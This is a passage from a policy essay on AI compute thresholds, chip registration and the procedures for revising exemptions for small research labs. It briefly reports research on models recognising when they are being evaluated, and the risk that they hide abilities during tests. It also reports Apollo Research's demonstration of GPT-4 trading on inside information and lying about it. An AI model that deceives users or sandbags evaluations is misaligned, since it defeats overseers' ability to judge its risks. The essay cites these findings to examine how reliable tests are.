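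Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could start with the largest sites. States might declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, then move on to smaller ones as inspectors got better at finding them. They compare this to the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. This approach would give states more time to hide chips, but it would at least keep the formal limit for small users close to what anyone could enforce fairly. If inspectors can't check a limit of 16, the burden falls mostly on the universities that declare their servers rather than on those that keep quiet.

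### Registering small holdings without monitoring them

A possible compromise is to require owners of small holdings to register their chips but exempt them from monitoring. The student's group would report that it had 24 H100s, where they were and who was responsible for them. It wouldn't have to disclose its code, its data or the purpose of its training runs, and no inspector would visit.

States that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol must tell the agency the quantities, uses and locations of nuclear material they have exempted from ordinary safeguards under paragraph 37. A chip register could follow this precedent but require less information, since there is no need to record how the chips are used.

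Some governments may be moving towards registration for larger sites. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use gives some indication of how hard the chips are working, so these disclosures would show slightly more than who owns the chips.

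Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent. They expect few chips to be missing once states have catalogued the large clusters, and they hope whistleblowers will help find the rest. In their draft, they ask states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and notice new clusters.

Yet the draft would create much of a register anyway. States would have to notify the technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for its approval. The body would also track newly made chips until they are installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, these rules leave a small laboratory no obvious way to buy new chips and keep them unmonitored, so its exemption would last only as long as its existing hardware. Openly registering small purchases would be better for the laboratory.

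Registration would help most with catching honest mistakes and adding exempt amounts together. The authority could see that three departments had servers in the same building, or that one company owned 40 small sites, and ask them about it. It could also compare the register with sales. If dealers had sold 1,000 chips to small users in a region and owners had registered 900, the authority could look for the other 100. A register couldn't show whether the chips were working together, and people planning something illegal would be the least likely to register.

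A register of small AI laboratories and their addresses would reduce their privacy even if nobody looked at their computations. It would interest thieves, commercial rivals and foreign intelligence services, and a government that disliked a research group could use it to find the group's machines. The register would also make the exemption easier to withdraw, because an authority that later wanted to monitor or disable small clusters would already know where they were. An exemption that requires laboratories to give the authority their addresses won't reassure people who want it because they distrust the authority.

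Rule-makers could reduce these risks and still keep some of the benefits. Dealers could keep the sales records and release them only under a court order. A national office could hold the addresses and pass only totals to the treaty body, or the law could forbid using the register for anything except checking whether holdings belong together. A government willing to change the law could undo any of these limits. If anyone builds chips that can verify the size of their own cluster, as the designers of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees propose, rule-makers would need less of a register.

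Whether registration is worth it depends largely on how low the threshold is. Under a rule that regulates training only above 10^25 FLOP, the student's 24 chips would need more than 13 years to reach the threshold, even in 8-bit format at 50% utilisation, so knowing her address would add almost nothing to safety. Under the draft treaty, the same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in five days and the ban at 10^24 in about 16 months, so an authority that believed in those limits would have a serious reason to know about the chips. It could reasonably start by requiring registration for purchases above eight H100-equivalents, which would leave out single cards and most hobbyists, and lower that figure only if it found people assembling larger clusters from smaller orders.

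## Who may move the line, and on what evidence

An exemption that suits a small laboratory today may be too generous or too strict in three years, so somebody needs the power to change it. A group that has bought 16 H100s will care about that power almost as much as about the current threshold, because a threshold of 10^23 FLOP is of little use to them if an official can cut it to 10^21 next month without giving a reason.

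### Four ways to change a threshold

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power the legislators have given it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the Commission can move the figure up or down. Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either body can block the change within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Blocking it takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so no single country can block it alone. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, cite this procedure as an example.

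California's SB 53 doesn't let any agency change its threshold of 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Among other things, it has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them. The legislature would then have to pass a new law to make any change, and the governor could veto it. This gives developers stability, but an outdated threshold could stay in place for years if the legislature doesn't act. SB 53 still improves on SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out to the state's advisers that SB 1047 had no updating mechanism beyond an adjustment for inflation.

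The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows much faster changes. Its technical body can revise the thresholds unless a member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, vetoes the change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the limit of 16 H100s or the boundaries of restricted research. An urgent change lapses after 30 days unless both countries on the Council approve it.

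Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower chip limit. If the Director-General imposed that limit, the doctoral student's 16 chips would become a covered cluster the same day. States get 120 days to move such clusters into declared facilities when the treaty takes effect, but Article III provides no similar period after an urgent cut. Her university might pay to move the chips, only for the old limit to return a month later because one of the two governments had withheld its approval.

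Changes to the treaty's main text need a consensus of the Council. Other countries can recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. The Council also holds a review conference every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues think may be too long. They want major revisions to be difficult so that short-term pressure doesn't weaken the treaty. They also worry that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

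Under the flexHEG proposal, changing a threshold requires installing new software on every device. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer stores in each guarantee processor. A device accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it, and the device locks if its old ruleset expires before it accepts a new one. A ruleset might last three months, though the earliest versions might last only one month so that their designers could fix mistakes quickly. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

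If every approver must sign off on a change to the threshold, small users are protected from a sudden cut, because even the approver least worried about AI has to agree to it. The rule also lets the most worried approver block any increase. A threshold that started too low might therefore stay too low, even if most governments came to see no point in keeping it there.

The power to extend old rules can also be misused. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which ruleset they are running, although a state might claim to have lost some chips in transit. If an extension needs two of three approvers, two of them can threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless the third gives in. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority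 of states set the rules. A hostile majority could then slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, so each major state would probably demand enough votes to block new rules.

| Procedure | Who decides | How fast | Who can block a change | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | usually three to six months after adoption | Parliament or Council | old threshold stays |
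| SB 53 | state legislature, after yearly advice | as long as a bill takes | legislature or governor | old threshold stays |
| Draft treaty, ordinary change | technical body | no fixed period | United States or China | old threshold stays |
| Draft treaty, urgent change | Director-General | immediately | United States or China, by withholding approval | old threshold returns after 30 days |
| FlexHEG, new ruleset | all approver states | for example, within three months | any approver | a majority extends the old rules, or devices lock |

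The last column matters most to a small user. In Europe and California, a deadlock doesn't change her position, but under flexHEG it could stop her chips unless a majority signs an extension or the designers have built in a baseline that stays in force after the expiry.

The signing rules don't apply to chips without a guarantee processor. Countries would have to keep negotiating how many of these chips an owner may connect. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no mechanism could stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the processor out.

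### Reasons to lower the line and reasons to raise it

Barnett makes the usual argument for lowering an exemption threshold, that better training methods could bring dangerous models below it. The argument for raising it gets less attention. Arnold and Bernardo, of the Institute for Law & AI, expect any fixed threshold to become unsuitable by default. The law becomes underinclusive if better algorithms, distillation or longer reasoning make models below the threshold dangerous, and overinclusive if developers of large models must still comply after those models turn out to pose few or manageable risks. Arnold and Bernardo say officials should want to remove the duties on these developers after enough experience.

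Better safeguards can justify a higher threshold even if models are as capable as before. For example, if a regulator had set a low exemption because small models could find flaws in hospital software, it could raise the exemption once hospitals had repaired their systems, because the same models would then pose less risk. Aarne and Petrie would likewise raise the size limit on clusters of ordinary chips if inspectors proved good at overseeing them, and lower it if oversight failed.

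A threshold can also be too high and too low at once, which Arnold and Bernardo call unfortunate but entirely plausible. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP might restrict a harmless speech-transcription model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP while exempting a dangerous biological model trained with 10^22 FLOP. Moving the threshold in either direction would then correct one mistake and worsen the other.

In such cases, Arnold and Bernardo recommend tools other than the threshold, including separate definitions, complete exclusions for some groups and a process through which a developer can qualify for an exemption. The design of that process would matter a great deal to a small group. A regulator might require evidence and a decision for each model, or it might presume that a model qualifies once the developer has declared certain facts, so that a student could use the exemption without waiting months for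 an answer.

They also take seriously the fear that an agency will stretch its powers, which a legislature can guard against with a purpose clause that limits future updates. One of their examples would direct the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk to public health and safety". For open-source models, they suggest making it harder to add restrictions than to leave them off. The regulator would have to show that the models materially increase a particular risk, that milder measures wouldn't control it, and that the restriction is narrow. A legislature could require the same justification before anyone lowered the threshold for exemption from remote disabling.

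### What a test would have to show

Reviewers of the exemption need to know the smallest computation that can produce a dangerous ability. If testers find that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gives novices real help in making a pathogen, that is a good reason to worry about the model, but it is weak evidence about whether an exemption at 10^23 FLOP is safe.

Researchers could estimate how much compute an ability requires by training a series of models with the same methods, using for example 10^22, 3 × 10^22, 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and giving them all the same tests. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the series would cost about $310,000. If the ability first appeared at 10^23 FLOP, it would require between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with those methods. Another developer with better data might need less. The researchers would also have to report any larger model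 that theirs had learned from.

The draft treaty's technical body would collect some of this evidence, since it may test models from declared training runs to find out whether the thresholds need to change. But nobody declares runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the body would learn about exempt models mainly by studying slightly larger ones. Studying these would still give some warning, because a dangerous ability will often appear in larger models first.

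Reviewers also need to know how hard the testers tried. A model may fail a task when simply asked to do it, then succeed after some fine-tuning, with better prompts or with access to a search engine. Such techniques can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. If testers left one out, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could have the abilities they would expect at 5 × 10^23 or more. A useful test report would list the techniques tried, the hours experts spent and the computing power used. It would go out of date if somebody discovered a better technique, so Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods.

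Tests can also misjudge how much a model would help someone in practice. A model that answers written questions about viruses may be no help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. But a test that stops after one failed attempt will underestimate what a criminal who keeps trying could do with the same model.

Even good tests can measure capability only up to a limit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least 16 hours", which shows that the model is very capable but not how capable. An exempt model would probably score well below the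 limit, so the limit matters more for judging how far exempt models lag behind the frontier than for testing them. METR's figures also depend on how it analyses the results. A correction in March 2026 cut its values for recent models by up to 20%.

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. But a model that hid an ability during tests would look safer than it was, and reviewers might raise the exemption threshold as a result.

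### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

One convincing demonstration can show that a model is able to do something. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, showed GPT-4 committing insider trading in a simulation and then lying about it. Nobody had instructed it to do either. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites this as one of the unexpected behaviours that researchers have found. To show that GPT-4 would never do such a thing, Apollo would have had to test it in every situation in which somebody might use it.

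Suppose testers ask a small model to carry out a cyberattack 300 times, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at a 1% success rate would still expect about ten successes. The calculation also covers only the prompts and tools the testers used, so an attacker with a better method might succeed much more often.

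Positive results can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answers during training or the test may have left out the hardest steps. But other laboratories can repeat a positive result and check for these faults, whereas repeating an unsuccessful search only shows that the same search fails again.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have their expert panel use test results to revise the limit, but they don't want tests to be the main trigger for a pause, because tests can miss unknown risks.

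A regulator who treats the evidence this way may lower the threshold after each alarming result but never raise it, because no reassuring result is strong enough. To prevent this, the law should specify in advance what would justify an increase. For instance, it could require that independent teams using the best known techniques have failed for two years to find the dangerous ability, or that defences against it are proven to be in use. The regulator could then raise the threshold in small steps and test again after each one.

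### An illustrative revision

The numbers in this invented example are not recommendations. A regulator exempts training runs up to 10^23 FLOP from remote disabling and reviews the figure every 12 months. At today's review, testers confirm a hazardous ability in a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The regulator assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

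The exemption looks safe for now, because the hazard takes five times as much compute. After t years, however, the amount needed will be

hazard level = (5 × 10^23) / 3^t.

The hazard level will fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in one year and to 10^23, the current exemption, after about 17.6 months. An unchanged exemption would therefore stay below the hazard level until the next review, but not until the one after that.

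The regulator also has to allow for error. The testers found the ability at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it may already be possible with less, and someone may invent a better way to draw it out of a smaller model. The regulator chooses a safety margin of five, the lower of the two figures for improvements after training. The new exemption has to keep that margin until the next review:

new exemption = (1.7 × 10^23) / 5 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

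A margin of two would have given 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a margin of ten would have given 1.7 × 10^22. Choosing the margin partly involves judging how much harm the ability could do, so the testers shouldn't choose it alone.

The new limit allows the student's 16 H100s to train for about 61 days in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation, down from about six months. Her three-week run of 1.15 × 10^22 FLOP is still exempt. If nothing else changes, next year's review will lower the limit to 1.1 × 10^22, and the same run will slightly exceed it.

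Now suppose the regulator misses next year's review and the one after it, perhaps because of an election or a budget dispute. The table gives the position at the end of each year:

| Years from now | Compute needed for the hazard | Exemption with yearly reviews | Exemption if reviews stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 (5 times below) | 3.3 × 10^22 (5 times below) |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^22 (5 times below) | 3.3 × 10^22 (1.7 times below) |
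| 3 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^21 (5 times below) | 3.3 × 10^22 (above the hazard) |

One missed review uses up most of the margin. If the regulator also misses the second, exempt runs can produce the hazardous ability starting about 30 months after the original finding.

A legislature could instead make the threshold fall by two-thirds automatically whenever the regulator missed a review. That would preserve the margin if the assumed rate was right, but the student would lose most of her exemption because of the regulator's failure. It would be fairer to require an emergency review within, say, three months, and to make the automatic cut only if the regulator missed that review too. The margin is large enough to cover the delay.

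The assumed rate of efficiency improvement matters more than a short delay. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the margin at the end of the first year would be 2.5 instead of five. If it improved sixteenfold, the hazard level would fall just below the new exemption before the year ended. If it improved 1.5-fold, the margin would be ten, and the cut would have been deeper than necessary. Each review should therefore repeat the experiments instead of dividing last year's figure by three.

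### How firm a promise can be

A laboratory that buys chips expects to use them for several years. In the example, its exemption falls by almost 90% in little more than a year. The regulator has good reasons for each cut, but they don't help a group whose research plan depended on the old limit.

Giving notice would help. Arnold and Bernardo recommend predictable reviews, set procedures and a chance for affected people to comment, while keeping the ability to update more quickly when necessary. Notice has a price, though, which the same example can show. If each cut takes effect six months after the review, the new exemption must stay safe for 18 months from the finding instead of 12. With the same margin, that gives

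(5 × 10^23) / (3^1.5 × 5) ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP,

compared with 3.3 × 10^22 without notice. Small users would get a more predictable exemption, but a smaller one. The old limit would also stay in force for another six months, during which the hazard level would fall to 2.9 × 10^23, still almost three times that limit.

The regulator could also let people finish runs that they started lawfully. Such a run mostly uses the methods available when it began, and as long as it does, later progress doesn't make it more dangerous. A new run of the same size would be a greater concern. The rule should require the student to keep to her original code and data and stay below the old threshold, and it should prevent developers from starting a hundred runs the day before the threshold is cut and finishing them over the next year. In an emergency, the authority might still have to stop a protected run, but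 it could let the student save her model first and compensate her for the lost work.

The draft treaty protects models finished before it takes effect, but Article III does not protect a run still in progress when the Director-General lowers a threshold.

Firmer promises need a rule that limits future rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss building such limits into flexHEG chips, so that even those who approve new rules couldn't break them. They doubt that anyone could write a general principle, such as a ban on rules that disadvantage particular states, precisely enough for a chip to apply. A ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter, would be easier. Designers could create one by not forcing updates, since owners would install only those that let them do more.

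A ratchet would protect the student from every later cut to the threshold, but it would prevent governments from responding to new evidence or making owners repair security flaws. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit governments frightened by a major incident. Those governments could begin by banning all computations above a moderate FLOP threshold, then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe.

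The ratchet suits an entire exemption poorly but may suit a small part of it. The law could set an adjustable exemption that the regulator reviews every year, with a fixed core inside it that chips always allow. A student who wanted certainty could keep her most important work within the core and use the rest of the exemption while it lasted.

The two parts would probably use different units, because a total number of FLOP suits the training rule while a number of chips suits the hardware. Suppose the core allows clusters of eight H100s and the adjustable exemption is 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, as in the example's third year. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would reach that limit in about two weeks. After that, the student's run would no longer be exempt, but the authority couldn't disable her chips remotely, though it could still enforce the limit in other ways. If legislators found that unacceptable,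 they would have to choose a smaller core before the chips were made.
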